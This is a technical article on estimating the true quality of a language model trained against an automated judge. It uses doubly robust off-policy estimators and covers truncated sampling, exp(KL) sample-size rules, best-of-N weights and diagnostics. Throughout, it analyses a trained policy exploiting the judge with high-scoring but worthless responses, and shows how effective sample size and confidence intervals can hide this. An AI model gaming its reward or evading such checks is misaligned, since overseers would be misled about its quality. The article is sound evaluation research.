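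Once a rule discards a token, every response that contains the token at that point has probability zero under the old policy. The log can't contain such a response, so no residual corrects the judge's score for it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that the doubly robust estimate then combines a corrected estimate for the responses that the old policy could produce with the reward model's uncorrected prediction for the others. The remaining bias is the sum of π·e over the unsupported responses, and a larger log doesn't reduce it.

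In the exploit example, suppose the log came from a truncated sampler whose cutoff removed the 1% of responses that were exploits. The log then contains only plain and careful answers, which the judge scores without error. Every residual is zero, so the estimate for the trained policy is 0.967, although its true value is 0.254. The problem would show up in the average weight. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight falls short of 1 by exactly the share of the new policy's responses that the old policy could not produce. Here that average would be 0.11.

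Sachdeva and colleagues also tested policies optimised against such estimates. On image-classification and credit-card data, they set every logging probability below 0.01 to zero and then trained policies to score well on several estimates. Policies trained on the doubly robust estimate did well when the reward model was good, but were substantially worse when the researchers withheld input features from the reward model. They note that the estimator has no safeguard against this.

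*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the next token in human-written text falls outside what a truncated model could have produced. Across five open models and three kinds of text, top-p sampling excluded 8.0% of the human-written tokens at p = 0.9 and 3.9% at p = 0.95, while top-k sampling with k = 10 excluded 18.1%. Among rules that keep every token above a minimum probability, the best still excluded about 4%.

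A model trained from π0 will stay closer to π0 than a human writer does, so these rates are probably too high here. But a single excluded token makes a whole response unreachable. If the old sampler excluded just 0.1% of the new model's tokens, independently at each step, 39% of its 500-token responses would be impossible under the logging policy. Independence is a simplification. As Garcés Arias and colleagues point out, exclusions can depend on one another, so token rates alone don't determine how many whole passages are unreachable. Training against the judge makes exclusion more likely because it favours high-scoring responses even when they were improbable under the old model, and truncation discards improbable tokens.

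Changing the temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities but does not by itself remove any possible responses. However, Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that software defaults can add truncation to the user's settings. A team may therefore wrongly believe it sampled from the full model. Greedy decoding leaves only one possible response per prompt in the log.

### Are the recorded probabilities the real ones?

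Truncation also changes the probabilities of the responses that survive it. The sampler divides each remaining token's probability by the total that it kept, so the true logging probability is higher than the one the model reports. If the sampler keeps 99% of the probability at each of 200 steps, the true probability of a response is 1/0.99²⁰⁰, or about 7.5 times, the model's own figure. A team that feeds old responses back through the model and uses the raw result will get weights 7.5 times too large, and a correction too large by the same factor. (If the new model also samples with truncation, the numerator needs a similar adjustment, using the totals that the new model's sampler keeps.)

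The team therefore needs to know exactly which sampling rule produced the log. Khanbayov and Kurban compared two common rules, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05, on school mathematics problems. The min-p rule keeps tokens at least a twentieth as probable as the most likely token. They used shared random draws to keep the outputs identical for as long as possible, but the outputs had diverged in 73% of cases within 256 tokens and in 93.5% within 1,024. Yet accuracy differed by at most about 2.4 percentage points within each of the eight pairs of samplers for which they measured both accuracy and divergence. Someone checking only the quality of the answers could easily confuse two samplers that need quite different weights.

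Even with the right rule, recomputing the probabilities later may not reproduce them. Khanbayov and Kurban processed one prompt at a time in all their experiments because a model's token scores change with the number of prompts it processes together. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where one program generates the responses and another computes the probabilities for the update. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (jianyuh, 2025) reports that the DeepSeek team addressed it by reusing the sampler's truncation choices during training and sending each token through the same parts of the network as before. An evaluation team could do this too. Reusing the old truncation makes the ratio consistent for logged responses, but it doesn't recover the responses that truncation removed, and applying it to the new model as well changes which policy the estimate describes.

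The safest course is to record the sampler's probabilities as it generates the response. Dudík and colleagues call this perfect logging, and say that engineering constraints rarely allow it in large systems such as web search and advertising.

The randomized experiments of Lin and colleagues avoid this problem because each reader gets one text at random from a collection of n, so each text has probability 1/n. But every text outside the collection has probability zero, and a language model nearly always writes such texts. The experiments therefore lack support for them, and knowing the probabilities exactly is of little use. If we instead treat the collection as a sample from some wider source of text, the relevant probability is that of the source, which isn't 1/n and which nobody knows.

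### Did the log train the judge or the policy?

A judge trained on the logged ratings will look too accurate on them. If it has memorised every logged rating, its residuals are all zero and the estimate is again the direct method, whatever the judge's errors on new responses. Portugaly and Pfeiffer criticise a milder form of this problem in an earlier study of website experiments, which used decision trees to predict outcomes on their own training data. A tree puts each record in the same group as it did in training, so the prediction is partly based on the outcome it is supposed to predict.

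Because data are often scarce, Dudík and colleagues knowingly broke the rule in some of their experiments and expected the effect to be weak. That expectation was reasonable for a linear predictor, which can memorise little, but it is much riskier for a reward model with billions of parameters.

Optimising the policy turns this into a consistent upward bias. Suppose there are 100 styles of answer, each truly worth 0.5 and each making up 1% of the log. Each style's average rating differs from 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the judge learns these averages. A policy trained hard against the judge will use only the style with the highest average rating, which the judge scores at about 0.625 on average. The residuals for that style average exactly zero, because the judge's score is the average of those ratings, so the correction leaves the estimate at 0.625. On a second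 log, the average residual would be about −0.125, and the correction would bring the estimate back to about 0.5.

The usual remedy when labels are scarce is cross-fitting. The team divides the log into, say, five parts. For each part, it fits a judge to the other four and computes residuals on the held-out part. It then combines the five results. This uses every label for both training and correction, but never to correct a judge that was trained on it.

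This repairs the residuals if the policy is independent of the log, but it doesn't help if the policy was trained against a judge that had seen all five parts. In the example with 100 styles, the policy chose its style because that style's ratings, pooled across the five parts, were high by chance. In each part, the judge's score cancels, leaving the style's average rating in that part, and the five averages combine to give 0.625 again.

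The team also has to cross-fit the policy. Portugaly and Pfeiffer do this by fitting 1,000 models to random resamples of the data and basing the policy's decision for each record only on the models whose resamples left it out, about 37% of them. In 1,000 simulated trials on housing data, the resulting estimates closely followed the true effects. Their theorem requires only that the policy's decision and the predictions for each record be independent of the treatment that record received. The method suits small decision trees, but training even five language models for one evaluation is expensive, and the estimate would describe those five models instead of the one the team wants to release. Keeping some human ratings out of all training is simpler, although it leaves fewer for training the judge.

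### What training against the judge adds

Most of these failures come from choices unrelated to optimisation: who labels the log, how the old model samples, what the software records and which data the team reuses. Training need not remove support either. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is a reweighted π0, so it is zero wherever π0 is zero. If the penalty used the probabilities from which the old model sampled, the optimal policy would stay within the log's support. Support can fail when developers compute the penalty from the full softmax but collect the log with a truncated sampler, because training can then make responses common that the sampler had excluded.

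Training can directly break only one of the conditions, the log's independence. If the judge was trained on the log, a policy trained against that judge also depends on the log, even if the policy never trained on any logged response.

Otherwise, training magnifies the effect of mistakes that were already there. A kind of response missing from the logs, or a slightly wrong probability, barely affects the estimate while the new policy resembles the old one. Once the policy has learned to exploit the judge's error, the same mistake can leave nearly all of that error uncorrected. A team that meets all four conditions has an unbiased estimate at any β. But that means the estimate is correct on average over all the logs the team might have collected, and in the exploit example the entire correction comes from one record in a hundred.

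## How many logged labels would the correction need?

The number of labels needed depends on how rarely the old model produced the kind of response that the new model favours. In the exploit example, it did so fairly often, so a log of 1,000 labels contains about ten exploits, and the correction of −0.713 has a standard error of about 0.22. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.07, which is small enough for most decisions.

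Now suppose that only one in 100,000 of the old model's answers was an exploit, while the new model still produces exploits 89% of the time. The judge's average score is still 0.967 and the true value is still 0.254, but each exploit in the log now has a weight of about 89,000. About 99% of logs with 1,000 labels contain no exploit, so every residual is zero and the estimate is 0.967. Nearly all the other logs contain one exploit, which contributes −71.3 to the average, so the estimate is about −70. The average estimate over all possible logs is 0.254, as the proof shows, but no log of this size gives an estimate close to that.

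The team would need 100,000 labels to expect even one exploit among them. It would need about a hundred exploits, and therefore 10 million labels, to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the correction.

### The exp(KL) rule

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a rule for the general case, where responses don't fall into three types that a team can count. Importance sampling means reweighting a sample from one distribution to estimate an average over another, as the residual term does. The rule is that about exp(KL) logged responses are necessary and sufficient, provided that the log weights of the new model's responses are concentrated around their average.

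That average is the KL divergence by definition, so exp(KL) is roughly the weight of a typical response from the new model. The rule therefore requires a log long enough to include responses typical of the new model, which the old model produces much less often.

The exact statement has two halves. Let R be the root-mean-square residual over the new model's responses, and let P_π be a probability under the new model. If the log has n = exp(KL + t) responses, for some t ≥ 0, then the expected absolute error of the correction is at most

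R · [exp(−t/4) + 2·√P_π(ln w > KL + t/2)].

If the log has only n = exp(KL − t) responses, then for any δ between 0 and 1, the chance that the average weight in the log reaches 1 − δ is at most

exp(−t/2) + P_π(ln w ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ).

The average weight should be 1, so the second half implies that a log this short will probably miss a large part of what it is supposed to represent. Both bounds are useful only if ln w rarely differs from its average by as much as t/2, which is the concentration condition. If the log weights typically differ from their average by 4 nats, the rule determines the required number only to within a factor of exp(4) or more in either direction. The bounds are also loose. Even with no scatter in ln w, the first one falls below a tenth of R only when the log has more than 10,000 times exp(KL) responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they did not try to find the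 best constants.

Chatterjee and Diaconis's binomial example shows why the condition is plausible for text. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each with two options. The old model picks each option half the time, and the new model picks the first option 70% of the time. The log weight is then a sum of 100 independent terms, with an average of 8.2 nats and a standard deviation of 3.9. A response four times as long would have four times the average but only twice the standard deviation, so the log weights vary less relative to their average as responses get longer. Real tokens depend on one another, but the same tendency should hold if no single choice dominates.

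By the rule, this example needs roughly exp(8.2), or 3,700, logged responses, give or take the scatter. Making the variance small would take 1.16¹⁰⁰, or 2.8 million, because the variance averages over all possible logs, including very rare ones with gigantic weights. A single log can often give a good answer with fewer than 2.8 million responses.

The second half of the theorem is about the average weight, so it applies directly to the correction only if the residual is the same for every response. The correction can need fewer labels than the theorem gives, and it needs none if the judge is right about everything. It can need more if the judge's errors are confined to one kind of response. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate version for this case, which uses the KL divergence of the relevant responses alone instead of that of the whole policy. For the rare exploits, assuming the two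 models write the same mixture of them, that divergence is ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, so the rule gives 100,000 labels. Using the whole policy's divergence of 10 nats would have given only 22,000.

They also treat distributions of the form that training against a judge produces, a base distribution multiplied by the exponential of a score. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the standard deviation σ of the log weights for a given prompt is the standard deviation of the judge score under the new policy, divided by β. With exp(KL + kσ) responses, the average weight differs from 1 by at most exp(−kσ/4) + 4/k in expectation. With exp(KL − kσ) responses, the average weight probably falls well short of 1 if k is large. When the logged data pool many prompts, differences in KL between prompts add to the spread of the log weights.

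*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) covers the case between the two halves of the theorem. It considers a series of increasingly hard problems with increasingly large samples. The average weight converges to 1 if and only if w/n converges to zero, where w is the weight of a response drawn from the target distribution and n is the number of logged responses. This means n must be much larger than the weight of nearly every response the new model writes, not just the typical weight. If the log weights can scatter upwards without limit, as in a normal distribution, n must exceed exp(KL) by a factor that grows faster than the exponential of the scatter.

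### What a typical log recovers

The Gaussian model, in which true reward and judge error are independent and normal, makes it possible to calculate how much of the correction a log of a given size will contain. Let z be the judge score of a response, measured in standard deviations from the old model's average. Under the old model, z is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Training moves the mean to

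λ = s/β = √(2·KL)

and leaves the variance at 1. The importance weight is exp(λz − λ²/2), and its logarithm has standard deviation λ.

The highest z among 10,000 logged responses, m, is about 3.85 on average. At 10 nats, λ is 4.47, so the new model's average response scores higher than the top-scoring response in a typical log. Reweighting that log therefore cannot show how the judge behaves on the new model's typical responses.

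To put a number on this, suppose that the log represents every response with z below m in the right proportion and contains nothing above it. The average judge error at a given z is proportional to z. The full correction is therefore proportional to the average of z under the new model, which is λ, and the part that the log contains is proportional to the same average with everything above m left out, which is λ·Φ(m − λ) − φ(m − λ). (Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density.) Dividing the second by the first gives the share that a typical log recovers:

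Φ(m − λ) − φ(m − λ)/λ.

The table also gives the effective sample size. Over all possible responses, w has mean 1 and w² has mean exp(λ²), so the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−λ²) = exp(−2·KL) of the log. The last column gives the number of logged labels at which the log's typical maximum is high enough to recover 90%, calculated by inverting the formula for the recovered share.

| KL (nats) | λ | exp(KL) | Effective sample size of 10,000 labels | Share of the correction recovered from 10,000 labels | Labels needed to recover 90% |
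|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 3,679 | 99% | 300 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 7.4 | 183 | 93% | 4,500 |
| 5 | 3.16 | 148 | 0.45 | 65% | 450,000 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 22,000 | 0.00002 | 19% | 400 million |
| 20 | 6.32 | 485 million | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.4% | 100 trillion |

A log of 10,000 labels is enough for the correction when the KL divergence is 2 nats or less, but no conceivable log would be large enough at 20 nats. The values in the last column are far above exp(KL) because the log weights in this model are not tightly concentrated. At 5 nats their standard deviation is 3.2, and recovering 90% takes about exp(13) labels rather than exp(5).

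In the middle rows, the recovered share rises slowly as labels are added. At 10 nats, a hundred times as many labels would raise it from 19% to 57%. With 1,000 labels, which is closer to what many teams have, the share is 80% at 2 nats, 41% at 5 nats and 7% at 10 nats.

In the earlier example, at β = 0.5 the policy is 2.5 nats from the old one, the judged gain is 2.5 and the true gain is 2. With 10,000 logged labels, the correction typically removes 90% of the judge's error and gives an estimate of about 2.05. At β = 0.25 the distance is 10 nats, the judged gain is 5 and the true gain is 4. The same number of labels then typically gives a corrected estimate of 4.8, which still contains 80% of the judge's error.

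These percentages are approximate because a real log doesn't stop at a fixed cutoff. About 55% of logs have no response with z above 3.85. The rest recover more of the correction, sometimes far too much. At 10 nats, about three logs in a thousand contain a response with z above 5. Such a response has a weight of at least 233,000 and contributes, on average, at least 26 times the whole correction, which turns an estimated gain of 5 into a loss of more than 20. Without these few logs, the estimator would be biased. Chatterjee and Diaconis use a similar truncation in an informal argument, but they set the cutoff at the point above which a log is expected to contain one response. This gives m = 3.72 and lowers the recovered share from 65% to 60% at 5 nats, and from 19% to 16% at 10.

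The effective sample sizes below 1 in the table are averages over all possible logs, and rare logs with enormous weights dominate those averages. An actual log can't have an effective sample size below 1, because (Σw)² is never less than Σw². *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* links effective sample size to the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, and uses that divergence to state how large a sample must be. This standard is stricter than the exp(KL) rule, for the same reason that the variance was in the coin-flipping example. At 5 nats, it rules out a log that would recover nearly two-thirds of the correction in most cases.

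Training the policy against this particular judge affects the correction in two ways, although the weights would be the same if the policy had moved just as far for some other reason. The larger effect, as the covariance formula implies, is to create the average error that needs correcting. The smaller effect is to reduce the share of the correction that a typical log recovers, because training puts the judge's largest errors on responses missing from the log. At 10 nats, that share is 19%, whereas it would be Φ(m − λ), or 27%, if the judge overrated every response by the same amount.

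### Long responses and current training

The distances in the table are for whole responses. The divergence between two models over complete responses is the expected sum of their divergences at each token (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). Suppose the average is 0.01 nats per token, which is about enough to move an even choice between two words to 57–43. Over 100 tokens, the total is 1 nat, and the correction works well. Over 1,000 tokens, it is 10 nats, and a typical log of 10,000 labels recovers a fifth of the correction. Over 2,000 tokens, it is 20 nats, and the same log recovers almost none of it.

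The same pair of models can thus be easy to evaluate on short answers and practically impossible on long ones. The average divergence per token doesn't distinguish the two cases. *Features as Rewards*, for example, averages the per-token divergence between a trained policy and its base model over the tokens in factually supported and unsupported spans. That works for seeing where the model changed, which is the paper's purpose, but an evaluator has to add up the divergences over the whole response.

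Training changes some next-token probabilities much more than others. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with versions of it trained with two reinforcement learning methods, using solutions to competition mathematics problems. The probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions under one method and more than 98% under the other. Where they changed, training mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model. The old model could therefore have produced most of the new model's responses, though perhaps with very low probability.

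Sparse changes can still add up to a large distance. If 2% of the positions in a 5,000-token solution change by 0.1 nats each, the total is again 10 nats. The study doesn't show whether real totals are this high, because it measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed ln 2 at any token and can't be converted into KL. Its models were also rewarded for verifiably correct answers, so there was no judge to exploit. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, changed many more positions. If the model that produced the log predates a round of fine-tuning, it may be far from the new model even if the reinforcement learning that followed made only slight changes.

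Developers seldom publish the KL divergence between a released model and its predecessor, so it is hard to tell which row of the table applies to current training. Tang and Munos describe two cases in words. The first, which they call a low-KL regime, is the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on mathematics problems with a KL penalty. They suspect that the divergence there is about the same in either direction. Such agreement doesn't guarantee that a log will be adequate, because in the Gaussian model the two directions agree exactly at every distance. Their high-KL case is the gap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models of the same family. They also expect that long training runs, which let the policy move far from its starting point, may behave differently from the short one they tested.

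The correction needs many more labels as a training run gets longer. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. On that pattern, a policy with a divergence of 2.5 nats halfway through a run would reach 10 nats by the end. A typical log of 10,000 labels would recover 90% of the correction for the halfway policy but only 19% for the final one.

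A team can measure the distance between its own two models with little compute by generating responses from the new model, scoring them under both models and averaging the log weights. The size of the penalty cannot replace this measurement. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* varied the penalty to produce policies at different distances, found that the final judge score did not change steadily with the final divergence, and took this as a sign of considerable noise in training. Measuring the distance also gives the spread of the log weights, which the exp(KL) rule does not specify.

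### When the average weight is near zero

Xiang and colleagues prove a simple bound that needs neither normal distributions nor a KL divergence. In their second proposition, they assume that three things hold:

- No residual is larger than C in absolute value.
- With probability at least 1 − d, the average weight in the log is at most a.
- With probability at least 1 − d, the error of the direct method is at least b.

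Then, with probability at least 1 − 2d, the error of the doubly robust estimate is at least b − C·a.

The proof uses the fact that the correction, an average of weights times residuals, can't be larger than C times the average weight. A tiny average weight therefore means a tiny correction, which leaves an error of b nearly unchanged. On a five-point rating scale, for instance, no residual can exceed 4. In the Gaussian table at 20 nats, the average weight in a typical log is about 0.007, so the correction would be less than 0.03 points even if the judge were wrong by the full 4 points on every response.

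The proposition also requires every residual to be above some positive number c. The bound on the error doesn't use this condition, so it also holds when the judge overrates responses and the residuals are negative. The condition is used for a second result, that the estimate has a large variance. The average weight over all logs has to be 1. If the average weight within a log is at most a in all but a fraction d of logs, it must average at least (1 − a)/d in that fraction. With a = 0.18 and d = 0.05, that is more than 16. For the variance result, Xiang and colleagues also assume that the direct estimate and the correction are not so strongly correlated that their variations cancel.

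They checked the first bound in the simulation mentioned earlier, where the target's responses move by a distance τ in a direction that the predictor ignores. The simulation used exact weights, 1,000 labels and 200 repetitions. Ignoring the truncation of the distributions, the KL divergence is 2τ² nats. The table's third column gives the value that the direct method's error exceeded in 95% of repetitions, and the fourth gives the value that the average weight stayed below in 95%.

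| τ | KL (nats) | Direct method's error exceeded | Average weight stayed below | Mean error, prediction-powered | Mean error, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 1.37 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.72 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 18 | 7.9 | 0.18 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 32 | 9.8 | 0.0006 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 50 | 11.4 | 0.0000 | 9.5 | 11.5 |

The doubly robust estimate removed about three-quarters of the direct method's error at 2 nats, but practically none from 18 nats on. The proposition guarantees an error of at least 5.0 at τ = 3, where the smallest error among the repetitions that met its conditions was 6.1. It gives no useful bound at τ = 1 or 2, because the average weight there is often large enough to make b − C·a negative.

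At a distance of 8 nats, the doubly robust estimate was slightly worse on average than no correction. Most of its errors were moderate, but the estimate overshot badly on a few logs that contained a response with a huge weight, so the standard deviation of the error was 16. With only 200 labels, the mean error at this distance was 18 in a separate set of 100 repetitions.

Prediction-powered inference, which doesn't use the weights, had the smaller mean error in every row except the first. It removes the part of the judge's error that the old and new responses share, which is 2 points at every distance in this simulation. When the weights fail, the doubly robust estimate doesn't remove even this shared error, although the old labels are enough to measure it.

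### Best-of-N selection

A policy that heavily exploits the judge can still be evaluated if none of its weights can be large. The clearest case is best-of-N selection, in which the old model writes N responses and the judge selects the one it scores highest. A response can be selected only if it is among those N, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance of the old model writing it in a single attempt, so no weight can exceed N.

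The exact weights are easy to find if ties in the judge's scores are negligible. Let u be the fraction of the old model's responses to a prompt that the judge scores below the one in question. For the old model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A response wins if the other N − 1 all score below it, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N could be the winner, so

w = N·u^(N−1).

The mean of w² is N²/(2N − 1), and the effective sample size of a log with n labels is

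n(2N − 1)/N²,

or roughly 2n/N. With N = 16, 10,000 labels are worth about 1,211. With N = 1,000, they are worth about 20.

Best-of-16 is 1.8 nats from the old model, and best-of-1,000 is 5.9 nats from it. Gaussian policies at the same distances would have effective sample sizes of 255 and 0.07, so the ceiling makes a large difference. Even the 20 effective labels for best-of-1,000 are useful. With the standard deviations used before, 1 for the true reward and 0.5 for the judge error, the judge overstates the gain from best-of-1,000 by 0.72, and 10,000 logged labels are enough to estimate this error with a standard error of 0.20. For best-of-16, the overstatement is 0.39 and the standard error is 0.02.

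The weights are also easier to obtain than for a trained model. They depend only on where a response ranks among the old model's responses to the same prompt, so a team can estimate the weights without token probabilities by generating more responses from the old model and scoring them with the judge. The N candidates must come from the model and sampling settings that produced the log. If a newer model generates the candidates, the weights are no longer capped at N.

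The ceiling also doesn't help when N is larger than the log. In the most extreme test by Gao and colleagues, N was 60,000 and the distance was about 10 nats. Nearly all the selected responses would outscore everything in a log of 10,000, and under the same truncation as before, a typical log of that size would recover less than 3% of the correction. The Gaussian model gives 19% at the same distance because the new policy's scores are more spread out there, so more of them fall within the log's range. At N = 1,000, a log of 10,000 would recover about 93%, compared with 55% for a Gaussian policy at the same distance.

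## Can missing overlap hide exploitation from the reported figures?

It can, because a team computes most of its diagnostics from the log, and those figures describe only the responses that the log contains.

Suppose the old model writes an exploit once in a million responses, and the new model, after training against the judge, writes one 60% of the time. An exploit has a true reward of 0 and a judge score of 1. All other responses have an average true reward of 0.7, the judge scores them correctly, and the new model writes them in the same relative proportions as the old one. (If each of them had a reward of exactly 0.7, the new model would be the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β of about 0.021.) The new model's true value is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, but the direct method gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.88. Since the old model's value is 0.7, the estimate shows a large improvement even though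 quality has fallen by more than half.

Each ordinary response has a weight of 0.4 and each exploit a weight of 600,000. About 99% of logs with 10,000 labels contain no exploit, so their correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate is also 0.88. Nearly all the other logs contain one exploit, which contributes 600,000 × (−1)/10,000 = −60, so the estimate is about −59. The average correction over all logs is 0.01 × (−60) = −0.6, which is exactly the correction needed.

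An analyst who got −59 on a scale from 0 to 1 would suspect a software fault and discard the result. But the estimates average to the right value only when such results are included. If every team discarded them, the remaining estimates would average 0.88, and the procedure would amount to the direct method.

If exploits with weights of at least W make up a share α of the new model's output, the old model writes them at most α/W of the time. A log of n labels therefore contains none of them with a probability of at least (1 − α/W)ⁿ, or roughly 1 − nα/W when nα/W is small. In the example, nα/W is 10,000 × 0.6/600,000 = 0.01, so this probability is at least about 99%. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2023) derives an equivalent formula for neural networks that sample the states of a physical field.

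### What the log's figures look like

The table assumes 10,000 fresh responses and ordinary answers that all score 0.7.

| Figure | Log without an exploit (99% of logs) | Log with one exploit (nearly all the rest) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.88 | −59 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.877 to 0.883 | −177 to 58 |
| Effective sample size | 10,000 | 1.01 |
| Largest weight as a share of the total | 0.01% | 99.3% |
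| Average weight | 0.4 | 60.4 |

In the log without an exploit, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 100% of the log. It would be 0.03 if calculated over all possible logs, as in the Gaussian table. The figure from an actual log drops to about 1 only when the log contains an exploit, and by then the team has already noticed the problem from the estimate of −59.

*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) states that a low effective sample size is a symptom of trouble, but a high one doesn't imply that the method is working well. The survey also describes an alternative measure, the reciprocal of the largest weight's share, which is 10,000 here too. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) points out that a large effective sample size indicates only that the weights are not concentrated on a few samples. The paper studies methods that draw samples from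 several distributions at once, where the weights can look well balanced even though several of the distributions cover the same region. A team that pools logs from five older models could have a similar problem, because if all five avoid the exploit, the pooled logs are little better than logs from one model.

*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) measured how misleading the effective sample size can be. The target distribution had eight well-separated clusters, and the sampler covered only one, missing 87.1% of the target's probability. The effective sample size was still between 97.9% and 99.6% in every run. This sampler was an artificial test case, but trained neural networks gave similar results. Those that covered two clusters had effective sample sizes of 91% to 97% while missing 78% to 87% of the target.

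The effective sample size was high because each sampler fitted part of the target well. If a sampler had also produced many improbable samples, its weights would have been unequal and its effective sample size low. Likewise, if training had changed the new model's ordinary answers, their weights would vary and the effective sample size would fall. As long as the log contains no exploits, the effective sample size depends only on how much the ordinary answers have changed, so it would be the same whether the new model wrote exploits 1% of the time or 99%.

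The confidence interval is narrow because every residual in this log is zero, so the correction appears to have no uncertainty. The standard error of 0.0015 reflects only sampling error in the fresh responses, and the true value is about 400 of these standard errors below the estimate. Over all possible logs, the doubly robust estimate has a standard error of 6. The nominal 95% interval contains the true value in only about 1% of logs. Those are the logs with an exploit, and their intervals are too wide to be useful. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the log, doesn't help because this log contains no exploit to resample.

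Confidence intervals usually assume that the estimate is approximately normally distributed. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which tests these estimators on advertising data, warns that this assumption probably fails when the inverse logging probabilities are very large relative to the number of samples. The warning is sound, but it would not flag this log, where no weight exceeds 0.4. Landesberg and Narayan recommend estimating how heavy the tail of the weights is and checking that the average weighted residual is close to zero. The log passes both checks because its weights are all equal, which leaves no tail, and its average weighted residual is exactly zero.

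The team computes the KL divergence from fresh responses, so the missing exploits do affect it. It is 0.6 × ln 600,000 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or about 7.6 nats. By the exp(KL) rule, the team needs about 2,000 labels, and it has 10,000. But the rule requires the log weights of the new model's responses to lie close to their average, and here 60% of them are 13.3 and 40% are −0.9. The team would see this problem if it plotted the log weights instead of averaging them. Beh and colleagues' condition requires nearly all weights to be far smaller than the number of logged responses, but most of the new model's responses have weights 60 times that number.

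### The average weight

For the typical log, the average weight is the only figure in the table that shows a problem. It should be close to 1 but is 0.4, and the shortfall of 0.6 is the share of the new model's output that the log doesn't represent. Sachdeva and colleagues' result for responses the old model cannot produce has the same form, although here the old model could have produced the exploits but didn't in 10,000 attempts.

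An average weight of 0.4 is easy to recognise as abnormal when the weights don't vary too much. In the padding example, with 1,000 logged responses, the average would be between 0.96 and 1.04 in 95% of logs. The check also needs no human labels, so a team can run it on every logged response, rated or not.

*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends comparing the average weight with 1 as a sanity check for any estimator. In the paper's demonstration, the average weight, the effective sample size and the confidence intervals all led to the same conclusion. The demonstration gradually moved a policy away from the logging policy, which makes the weights on the logged actions increasingly unequal. In the exploit example, however, the ordinary answers stay the same and the new behaviour is absent from the log, so the weights stay equal and only their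 average changes.

The average weight limits how much error can go unnoticed. If exploits made up only 2% of the new model's output, a typical log would have an average weight of 0.98. The team might attribute the shortfall to chance, but the error in the estimate would be only 0.02. If the average weight is w̄ and no residual exceeds C in absolute value, the missing share of 1 − w̄ can bias the estimate by at most C × (1 − w̄). This assumes that the log represents the remaining responses in the right proportions. If the weights vary widely, a few large ones could make up the shortfall by chance.

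Xiang and colleagues proved a lower bound that puts the error in this example at 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2 or more. The actual error is 0.6 because the residuals on the ordinary answers are zero, while the bound allows for residuals as large as 1.

Bookkeeping errors can also cause a low average weight. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* presents the check as a way to detect wrongly recorded logging probabilities. Such errors can also hide a shortfall. Suppose the old sampler truncated its choices and kept 99.5% of the probability at each of 183 steps. A team that used the model's untruncated probabilities would get weights 2.5 times too large. The average weight would be 1.00, but the doubly robust estimate would still be 0.88.

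Software can also remove the warning, because many packages divide the weights by their own average (self-normalization), so any average computed afterwards is always 1. The method of Landesberg and Narayan rescales weights this way, so a team that uses it should compute the average from the raw weights first.

This check is possible for language models because their probabilities sum to 1, so the normalizing constant is known and a shortfall in the average weight is visible. In physics and statistics, the target distribution is often known only up to a constant, as it was in the experiments with eight clusters. The average weight then estimates that constant multiplied by the share of the target that the sampler covers, and the two factors can't be separated.

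### Target-typicality coverage

Landesberg and Narayan proposed a separate measure of overlap after finding that a high effective sample size did not make their weighted estimates reliable. It comes from a bound on precision, which they call the coverage-limited efficiency bound. Let T be any set of responses, α the probability that the new model writes a response in T, and β the same probability for the old model. For an estimate based on weighted human labels,

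standard error ≥ σ · [α/√(βn)] · √(1 + χ²),

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the ratings for any response in T. The term χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two models' responses within T, which is zero if both models write those responses in the same proportions.

The proof starts from the noise in the ratings. Weighting a rating by w multiplies its variance by w², so the variance of a weighted label is at least σ² times the average of w² over the old model's responses, counting only those in T. That average equals (α²/β)(1 + χ²). Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the bound. The bound also holds for the doubly robust estimate, because subtracting a fixed judge score from a rating doesn't change the rating's variance.

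In the example, let T be the exploits, so α is 0.6, β is one in a million and βn is 0.01. If people's ratings of an exploit had mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the standard error would be at least 0.1 × 0.6/0.1 = 0.6. If people always rated exploits exactly 0, σ would be zero and so would the bound. The actual standard error is 6 because the correction varies mainly with the judge's error on exploits, while the bound includes only the noise in the ratings.

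To use the bound, a team has to choose T, and it doesn't know that the exploits are the set that matters. Landesberg and Narayan choose the responses that are typical of the new model:

1. Generate fresh responses from the new model.
2. For each, compute the average surprisal per token, meaning the negative log-probability of the response under the new model divided by its length.
3. Find the value that 90% of the fresh responses do not exceed.
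4. Let T be all responses at or below that value.

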